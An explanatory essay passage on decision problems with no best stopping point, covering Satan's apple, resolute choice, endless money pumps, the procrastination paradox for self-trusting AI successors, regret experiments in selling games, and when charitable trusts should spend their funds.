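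Arntzenius answered in 2008 with a case in which evidential theorists end up poorer. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential theorist always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. A causal theorist ignores the predictor and always bets on the Yankees. Over ten games, the evidential theorist can expect to lose $7 and the causal theorist to win $7.

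An evidential theorist who could bind herself beforehand would have bet on the Yankees too, so by the Binding Principle her losses do not count against her theory. The principle does not excuse a causal theorist's losses in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before the theorist was born, because binding herself could not change it. The principle therefore protects causal decision theory from Satan's apple but removes one of its replies to Newcomb's problem.

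The Binding Principle would also excuse some odd behaviour. In a case from Reed Richter, a man stands halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city she predicted he would visit. With each step towards one city he grows more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. Either city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. A causal theorist who keeps changing direction will spend four hours wandering in the desert, tired and thirsty, and can foresee this. Under the Binding Principle, this is not a fault in the theory if he could have bound himself to one city.

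Meacham's main objection is that an agent with binding options is in a different situation from one without them. He compares this with an earlier attempt to rescue causal decision theory by letting the man choose his city at random. A coin whose result Death could not predict would give him a 50 per cent chance of living, but he has no such coin. Meacham remarks that omniscience would be useful too, but nobody thinks this justifies a theory whose advice is bad for people who lack it.

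Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories avoid the bad result here. In his own example, *cohesive decision theory*, the agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. The agent evaluates a complete strategy S by adding up ic(w : S) × iu(w) over all possible worlds w, where ic(w : S) is how likely the agent initially thought w would be if it followed S, and iu(w) is the utility it initially gave w. It then does what a best strategy prescribes for its present situation. If no strategy is best, Meacham lets decision theory accept any whose value is close enough to the supremum, or large enough if there is no supremum.

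This seems a fair criticism of the Binding Principle, though Meacham acknowledges that the alternative has drawbacks. An alcoholic might enjoy an evening in a bar without drinking, but expect to give in if she goes. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go, because "go and don't drink" is the best strategy and the theory doesn't account for the chance that she will depart from it. A theory that judges strategies as if the agent were sure to follow them may give poor advice to an agent who might not.

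It also never requires a waiting agent to stop. In the bounded game with a tolerance of 0.1, every policy of stopping at step 999 or later is acceptable. At step 999 the agent may stop, or it may continue under the policy of stopping at step 2,000. At step 2,000 it may continue under the policy of stopping at step 3,000, and it can go on like this forever without taking a forbidden step. Meacham notes the same limitation in Eve's case, where his theory permits her to stop taking pieces but does not oblige her to. He says that an obligation to stop requires a theory that gives weight to earlier plans.

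### Keeping to a plan

Meacham names Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as philosophers with theories of this kind. According to McClennen's theory of *resolute choice*, an agent that has adopted a good plan can rationally carry it out even when another act would look better without the plan. A resolute Eve who has settled on a hundred pieces refuses the 101st. A resolute agent that has settled on step 1,000 of the linear game stops there, although the payoff at step 1,001 is 1 higher.

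The obvious objection is that a plan is worth keeping only if there is some reason not to change it. Arntzenius and colleagues mention Ulysses, who bound himself because he expected the Sirens to distort his values. A waiting agent faces no such distortion. At step 1,000 it wants what it wanted at the start, and by those values stopping at step 1,001 was always the better plan. In the no influence case, they would add that Eve gains nothing by refusing an extra piece.

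A resolute agent can answer that it is comparing two ways of treating its plans, rather than two stopping steps. If it revises its plan whenever it would gain by it, it will never stop, and it knows this in advance. If it keeps the plan, it gets 1,000. A single revision would do no harm, but the argument for the first revision applies equally to every later one.

This is a good reason to limit revisions, even for an agent that cannot bind itself, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be. An agent that allows itself one delay of a thousand steps gets 2,000, and one that allows itself two gets 3,000, so choosing the number of revisions is another game in which a larger number is always better. Resolute choice explains how an agent can stop at the step it picked, but the agent still has to pick that step arbitrarily, like someone who has to name a lifespan.

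Whether an agent can simply decide to be resolute is partly a factual question. Arntzenius and colleagues count the ability to become "someone who will unreflectively follow" a plan as a form of binding, and they think rational people should welcome it. An agent that has this ability and still waits forever has no excuse on either view. The dispute is about an agent that will reconsider from scratch at every step.

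### Endless money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each of which an agent willingly accepts, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the standard example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, this person trades A for C, trades C for B, and then gives up B and a small sum to get A back.

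The bounded waiting game can also serve as a money pump. Suppose a trader sells numbered tickets, and ticket n can be cashed for 100n/(n+1). An agent with ticket 1 gains 16.7 by exchanging it for ticket 2, and another 8.3 by exchanging that for ticket 3. The trader charges half of the gain each time and makes the offers faster and faster, so that infinitely many fit into an hour. By the end of the hour, the agent has paid 25 in total and has no ticket, because it has handed back every one it held. It would then pay to start again with ticket 1.

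Yet there is nothing wrong with preferring a larger payment to a smaller one. Bartha, Barker and Hájek discuss Eve's similar position in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. Her preferences have no obvious defect, but they leave her open to a money pump. They consider whether she could escape by binding herself or by adjusting her expectations about her own choices as she deliberates. If such solutions fail, they conclude, money pump arguments are invalid, because being open to a pump does not prove that one's preferences are irrational.

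Arntzenius and colleagues reach a similar verdict about *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. They use an example from Vann McGee. A man tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers Bill an endless list of bets:

- Bet 1 wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1, and loses $1 if tails never comes.
- Bet 2 wins $9 if it comes on toss 2, and loses $4 if it comes on toss 1.
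- Bet 3 wins $21 if it comes on toss 3, and loses $10 if it comes on toss 2.

Later bets follow the same pattern. The first bet is worth $1.50 on average, the first two together $1.75 and the first ten about $1.999. But if Bill takes all of them, he loses $1 whatever happens. If the first tails comes on toss 2, for example, he wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, so Bill's loss doesn't prove that he should have put an upper limit on his utilities.

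A defender of money pumps can rely on finite ones instead, and there is a principled reason to do so. Someone with Gustafsson's cyclic preferences has no best option even among three, because each is worse than another. Eve and the waiting agent lack a best plan only when the number of choices is infinite. So a finite pump seems to show something about the preferences, while an endless one may show only that the options have no maximum.

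Others have used Eve's loss to argue against causal decision theory itself. Bales's *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* defends the theory against two such arguments and tries to clarify what one would need to succeed. One plausible requirement is that the agent would have avoided the bad outcome by following a better theory. Defenders can reply that Eve could have done better whichever theory she followed, because every set of pieces is worse than some other set. This reply is convincing if the complaint is only that she could have had more apple. It is less convincing if the complaint is that she lost the Garden, which she could have kept by refusing every piece.

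### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also put something off forever when it gains nothing by waiting. This paradox comes from research on artificial agents that rewrite themselves or build successors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, says that to such an agent "the future self is not privileged; it is just another part of the environment." The agent therefore needs reasons to trust its successor, as it would with any other machine.

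Suppose the agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the decision to its successor. If it can prove that somebody will press the button later, it leaves the button alone, and otherwise it presses it.

The agent at step 1 knows that its successor at step 2 will either press the button or leave it alone. The successor will leave it alone only if it has proved that a later agent will press it. The agent at step 1 trusts the successor's proofs, so it can prove that somebody will press the button in either case, and it leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about its own successor, so no agent ever presses the button, even though each has proved that one will.

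Something must be wrong with the proofs, and Löb's theorem gave logicians reason to expect it. By that theorem, a formal theory that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S also proves S. A theory that proved this for every statement would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) applies this to a machine considering changes to its own source code. The machine cannot affirm that even its present reasoning is sound, so it can hardly vouch for every judgement of a changed version.

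A natural way around this is to give each agent a different theory, which proves the soundness only of the next agent's theory. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless chains of this kind. If every theory in the chain includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then none of the theories can be true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can only describe systems that contain additional "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a system somebody may press the button, but at a step that comes after every step an agent could reach.

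If the chain has only a hundred theories, the last agent has no successor it can trust in this way, so it presses the button. The end of the chain works like a deadline in a waiting game, though the two problems are otherwise quite different.

| | Waiting game | Satan's apple, piece by piece | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does going on offer more? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is any policy best? | No | No | Yes, pressing at any step |
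| Would the agent do better if it knew it would always go on? | Yes, it would stop | No | Yes, it would press |

Pressing the button at step 1 is a best policy because it fully achieves the goal. The agent fails to do so only because it relies on a false proof. If it thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that its successors wouldn't press the button, it would do better to press it itself, and that would be enough to fix the failure. The same doubt has much less effect on an agent that gains by waiting, because the gain from another step can outweigh such a small risk for a long time.

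Researchers have looked for forms of self-trust weaker than a proof of soundness. The 2013 paper on rational agency suggests letting the second agent think but not act, so that it serves the first as a theorem-proving assistant. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements under which an agent roughly trusts its later probabilities, except for paradoxical sentences. Consider the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent is told that its future probability will be exactly 0.5, it considers the sentence very unlikely, since 0.5 is not below 0.5. If it is told only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5.

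More recently, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own reasoning, and proposed two replacements that avoid this. Such work may let an agent rely on its successors without being misled by them. It would not settle when a waiting agent should stop, because even with perfectly reliable successors, the agent would have to choose a step for them to stop at, and a later step would always yield more.

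## How people and charitable trusts decide when to stop

Experiments on selling suggest that regret often makes people wait longer, since those who have missed a high price tend to hold on in the hope that it will come back. The 2016 commenter, by contrast, treated regret as the only reason to stop. Charitable trusts face a problem closer to the one where waiting always pays more, because a fund that earns interest can seemingly always do more good next year.

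### Refusing to sell below a missed price

In *Too Proud to Stop*, Viefers and Strack (2014) had 44 students in Berlin play a selling game. Each student owned an imaginary stock that started at 40 points. Its price changed twice a second, rising by 6 per cent with probability 0.52 and otherwise falling by slightly less. Before each change, the stock had a 0.7 per cent chance of becoming worthless. A student who sold received the price minus a 40-point fee. Everyone played 65 rounds and was paid €10 for taking part, plus €0.15 for each point earned in one randomly chosen round. The students earned €12.30 on average.

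The students knew all the odds, and the game has a best policy. The price grows by about 0.4 per cent per move on average, which is less than the 0.7 per cent risk of losing everything. A student who cares only about the average payoff should sell the first time the price reaches 128.3. If the risk had been 0.3 per cent, waiting one more move would have been worthwhile at every price. Viefers and Strack exclude such cases from their model because a student who always waited would get nothing, so no policy would be best.

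Their formula for the chance of reaching a given price yields these averages:

| Plan to sell at | Chance of getting there | Points received | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.6 | 42.6% | 31.6 | 13.5 |
| 95.9 | 27.8% | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| 128.3 | 18.2% | 88.3 | 16.0 |
| 229.7 | 7.8% | 189.7 | 14.7 |
| Never | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Selling at 95.9 is nearly as good as selling at 128.3, so students lost little by missing the best price.

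Viefers and Strack then add regret about the past. Their regretful trader suffers in proportion to the gap between what they get and what they would have got by selling at the highest price so far. This makes waiting less attractive, because the price may reach a new peak and fall before the trader sells. With 80 per cent of the weight on the payoff and 20 per cent on regret, the planned selling price drops from 128.3 to 90.4.

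A regretful trader who keeps to this plan behaves just like one who sells at 90.4 out of caution, and the two differ only after a mistake. Suppose both fail to sell at 90.4, watch the price climb to 101.6, and then see it fall to 95.9. The cautious trader sells at once, but the regretful trader holds on because the regret of missing 101.6 will go away only if the price returns to that level. In this model, regret makes people plan to sell sooner but delays the sale once they have missed a peak.

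In 1,581 of the 2,860 rounds, the stock became worthless before the student sold it. Only 326 of the 1,279 sales were made the first time the stock reached the sale price, as the best policy requires. In 748 sales, the student sold below an earlier peak, but seldom by more than two or three price moves. According to the World Economic Forum's *Does regret lead to bad investment decisions?* (2014), a summary of the same experiment, past peaks made participants willing to gamble for prices up to 24 per cent higher than they had first planned.

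Slow reactions could explain some of this, because at two moves a second a student who tries to sell at the peak can easily miss it. Viefers and Strack therefore allowed for lapses of attention in their statistical model, and still found that adding regret improved the fit for 22 of the 44 students. For the other half, the simpler model without regret did at least as well. In the published version of *Too Proud to Stop*, Strack and Viefers (2021) accordingly say that "many" participants are reluctant to stop below a past peak.

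The students also learned from regret between rounds. If a stock kept rising after they sold it, they tended to hold out for a higher price the next time. This adjustment faded after about 20 rounds, but their selling prices never settled. Every student's highest and lowest selling prices were at least 50 points apart.

### Watching the price after selling

Students in Berlin could see what happened to the price after they sold. In Viefers and Strack's model, a trader who regrets missing the highest price of the whole round, before or after the sale, should behave like one who feels no regret. That price is the same whatever the trader does, so missing it lowers the value of every policy by the same amount.

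In *Dynamic Regret Avoidance* (2022), Fioretti, Vostroknutov and Coricelli tested whether people nevertheless respond to the prospect of seeing later prices. They had 154 participants at the University of Trento trade in 48 simulated markets, each lasting 50 periods of 0.8 seconds. Participants had to buy in period 15 and could sell at any time before the market closed, when any unsold asset was sold automatically. In half the markets, they would still see the price after selling, but not in the others. They received €10 plus their profit or minus their loss from one randomly chosen market.

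Each new price was 60 per cent of the current price plus 40 per cent of a random number between €0 and €10. On average, a price of €8 would fall to €6.80 and a price of €3 would rise to €3.80. Participants knew this formula and practised in six trial markets. Because each new price depended only on the current price and chance, a trader without regret would have ignored earlier peaks.

In one regression that Fioretti and colleagues report, a past peak that was €1 higher multiplied participants' odds of holding on in a given period by about 1.85 when later prices would stay hidden, and by about 1.5 when participants knew they would see those prices. Knowing they would see later prices also made participants less likely to sell early in a market. So both regret about a missed peak and the prospect of regretting selling too soon made participants sell later.

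The evidence about future regret is weaker. Participants were also more likely to hold on when they could expect a higher peak later, even if they would never see it after selling. Regret isn't needed to explain this, because they might have been able to sell at that peak. Only the extra effect of seeing later prices is evidence of regret, and in this regression it is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

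### Real investors

Owners of real stocks and homes also respond to past peaks. Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues found that a gain since purchase made investors about 50 per cent more likely to sell a stock that was still below its past peak, but 130 per cent more likely to sell one that had risen above it. The figures for homes were 40 and 96 per cent. Regret may explain this pattern, or owners may expect prices to return to their peak. Investors also bought more of a stock as it fell further below its peak, which is consistent with the second explanation. The laboratory evidence separates regret from such expectations better, because participants knew how the prices worked.

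Regret may also hasten a sale. *Make hay while the sun shines* (2024) uses records of US households' trades from 1991 to 1996. In 31.6 per cent of sales at a gain, the investor sold on the day the stock reached its highest price since purchase. When the peak was recent, investors were more likely to sell a winning stock the further it had fallen. The paper attributes this to panic, since investors who have just missed a peak may fear the greater regret of watching the price fall further. This is an interpretation, because trading records don't show what investors felt.

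The price can fall in all these cases, but the payment in a waiting game only rises, so an agent that stops gets the highest payment offered so far and has no past peak to regret. It can regret only missing the larger payments that come later. If it reacts to those as the Trento participants seemed to, it will wait longer. Regret therefore seems a poor candidate for the commenter's only reason to stop.

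That is a claim about what motivates people. The participants had limited time, and their games were sure to end. Even if regret had made all of them hold on, it would not follow that they were right to, let alone that an immortal agent indifferent to duration should do the same.

### When should a charitable trust spend its money?

A charity that values future people as much as present ones has more reason not to mind how long it waits than a student selling an imaginary stock. Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, considers a utilitarian founder who wants to maximise total human welfare. If the fund earns compound interest and people will always need help, closing it later means more money and more people helped, so whatever date the founder chooses, a later one would have been better.

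In *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?*, Buchanan describes a foundation with $100 million. Relieving one person of the symptoms of an incurable disease for a year costs $100, so the foundation can treat a million people now. If it earns 3 per cent a year after inflation and the price of treatment never rises, it can instead treat 1,030,000 people next year or four million in about 47 years. Buchanan rejects discounting here because he sees no moral reason to value a life less for coming later. The foundation therefore always seems to have a reason to wait, and if it keeps waiting, it never treats anyone.

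Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money, call a similar problem the philanthropist's paradox. Suppose a donor puts $1 million into a fund that doubles every 50 years after inflation.

| Year of payment | Amount paid |
|---|---|
| Now | $1 million |
| 50 | $2 million |
| 100 | $4 million |
| 200 | $16 million |
| 500 | about $1 billion |
| 1,000 | about $1 trillion |
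| Never | $0 |

This is the doubling version of the waiting game, with each step lasting 50 years. Even a donor who discounted the future would have no best date to stop unless their discount rate was at least the fund's growth rate, about 1.4 per cent a year.

### Reasons to pay out

Unlike the agent in a waiting game, donors have many reasons to give sooner. One is that a dollar may do less good as the world gets richer. If the cost of Buchanan's treatment rose by 3 per cent a year, the foundation could treat a million people whenever it chose, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Over long periods, investment returns and the rising cost of doing good may both roughly follow economic growth. If so, there is no general presumption in favour of waiting.

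Spending can also be an investment. At the conference where Buchanan presented his puzzle, a lawyer who runs a foundation said she would spend some of the money testing whether the disease was really incurable, and that spending now might make the treatment cheaper. If $10 million of research halved the price to $50, the remaining $90 million would treat 1.8 million people. Without the research, the foundation would have to wait about 20 years to treat that many. Her suggestion fits most of Buchanan's assumptions, but the foundation would still have to decide when to spend the $90 million.

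A fund might also grow large enough to solve every problem its donor cares about, and further growth would then be useless. The donor can use this as a stopping point only if the cost of solving those problems does not grow faster than the fund. Even then the wait could be very long, as could a wait until the last date when there are still people to help.

A more immediate reason to give early is to keep control of the money. Donors who mean to give later may never do so, and they can't ensure that trustees will spend the money well long after their deaths. They may also know of unusually good opportunities now. But they may know more later about what works, which is a reason to wait. A real donor therefore need not accept the paradox's assumptions, though these considerations don't settle how fast a particular charity should spend.

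A donor could also pay out part of the fund each year and let the rest grow. Suppose a fund of $100 earns 20 per cent a year. If it pays out 10 per cent of its opening balance each year, the fund and its payments both grow by 10 per cent a year. If it pays out 5 per cent, they grow by 15 per cent. The 10 per cent fund pays out more at first, but by the end of year 23 the 5 per cent fund has paid out slightly more in total, about $796 against $795, and it stays ahead from then on. A fund that pays out 2 per cent eventually overtakes both, while one that pays out nothing never helps anyone. Partial payments guarantee that some people get help, but there is still no best percentage for a patient donor to choose.

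### Donors who care only about people alive now

The paradox may seem to disappear if the donor doesn't care about people in the distant future. Some philosophers hold that only people who already exist matter morally, a view called presentism. A presentist donor will not want to wait a thousand years, because everyone who matters to them now will be dead by then.

Suppose the population stays the same size, a hundredth of those alive today die each year, and the fund benefits everyone equally. If the fund doubles every 50 years, then giving after t years does 2^(t/50) × (1 − t/100) times as much good for today's people as giving now. This peaks at about 1.06 after 28 years, so the donor plans to wait that long. But by then the donor cares about everyone alive at that time, including those born in the meantime. By the same calculation, it is then best to wait another 28 years.

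A presentist who recalculates each time will therefore never give, even though at the start they could name the best year to give. They resemble Lattimore and Hutter's agent that looks only two steps ahead, since both always have a best plan but later abandon it. The donor can avoid this by fixing the date in a binding trust deed, but will resent the deed 28 years later. A donor to future people who does not discount, by contrast, has no best year to write into the deed.

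### Fixed rules and fixed dates

A legal duty to spend may not exhaust a fund. As Buchanan describes US law, a philanthropic organisation must spend 5 per cent of its principal each year. A fund that earns 3 per cent a year and spends 5 per cent of the total at the end of each year halves in about 32 years, while one that earns 10 per cent and spends at the same rate doubles in about 16. Buchanan puts the returns of major foundations at 10 to 20 per cent, so most can obey the rule and keep growing. Some foundations choose to spend everything. Buchanan suspects that charities should generally spend faster, but calls this a gut reaction.

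A founder can avoid leaving trustees to decide when to stop by naming an end date. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen at 5 per cent interest. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the remaining £31,000 for another century, after which he expected it to reach £4,061,000. The trusts ended around 1990 with about $4.5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia, well short of his forecast.

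Franklin's plan guaranteed that the cities would eventually get the money, because the trustees had to obey the date he set, whether or not it was the best one. The loans were meant to do some good in the meantime. By his own reckoning, one more year would have added about £203,000 to each fund, so his arithmetic gave no reason to choose 200 years over 201.

When the London merchant Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left the bulk of his fortune, around £600,000, in a family trust. It was to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and then go to his male descendants. Fears that it would grow into an enormous private fortune led Parliament to pass the Accumulations Act 1800, which generally stopped people from using a will to let income accumulate for more than 21 years after their death. Like Franklin's 200-year term, the 21-year limit determined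 when accumulation had to end without anyone having to show that year 21 was better than year 22.

The Act came too late to apply to Thellusson's own will, which the courts upheld. The last member of the named generations died in 1856, and the House of Lords settled the remaining disputes in 1859. By then, legal costs and poor management had consumed most of the growth, and his heirs received little more than he had left six decades earlier.
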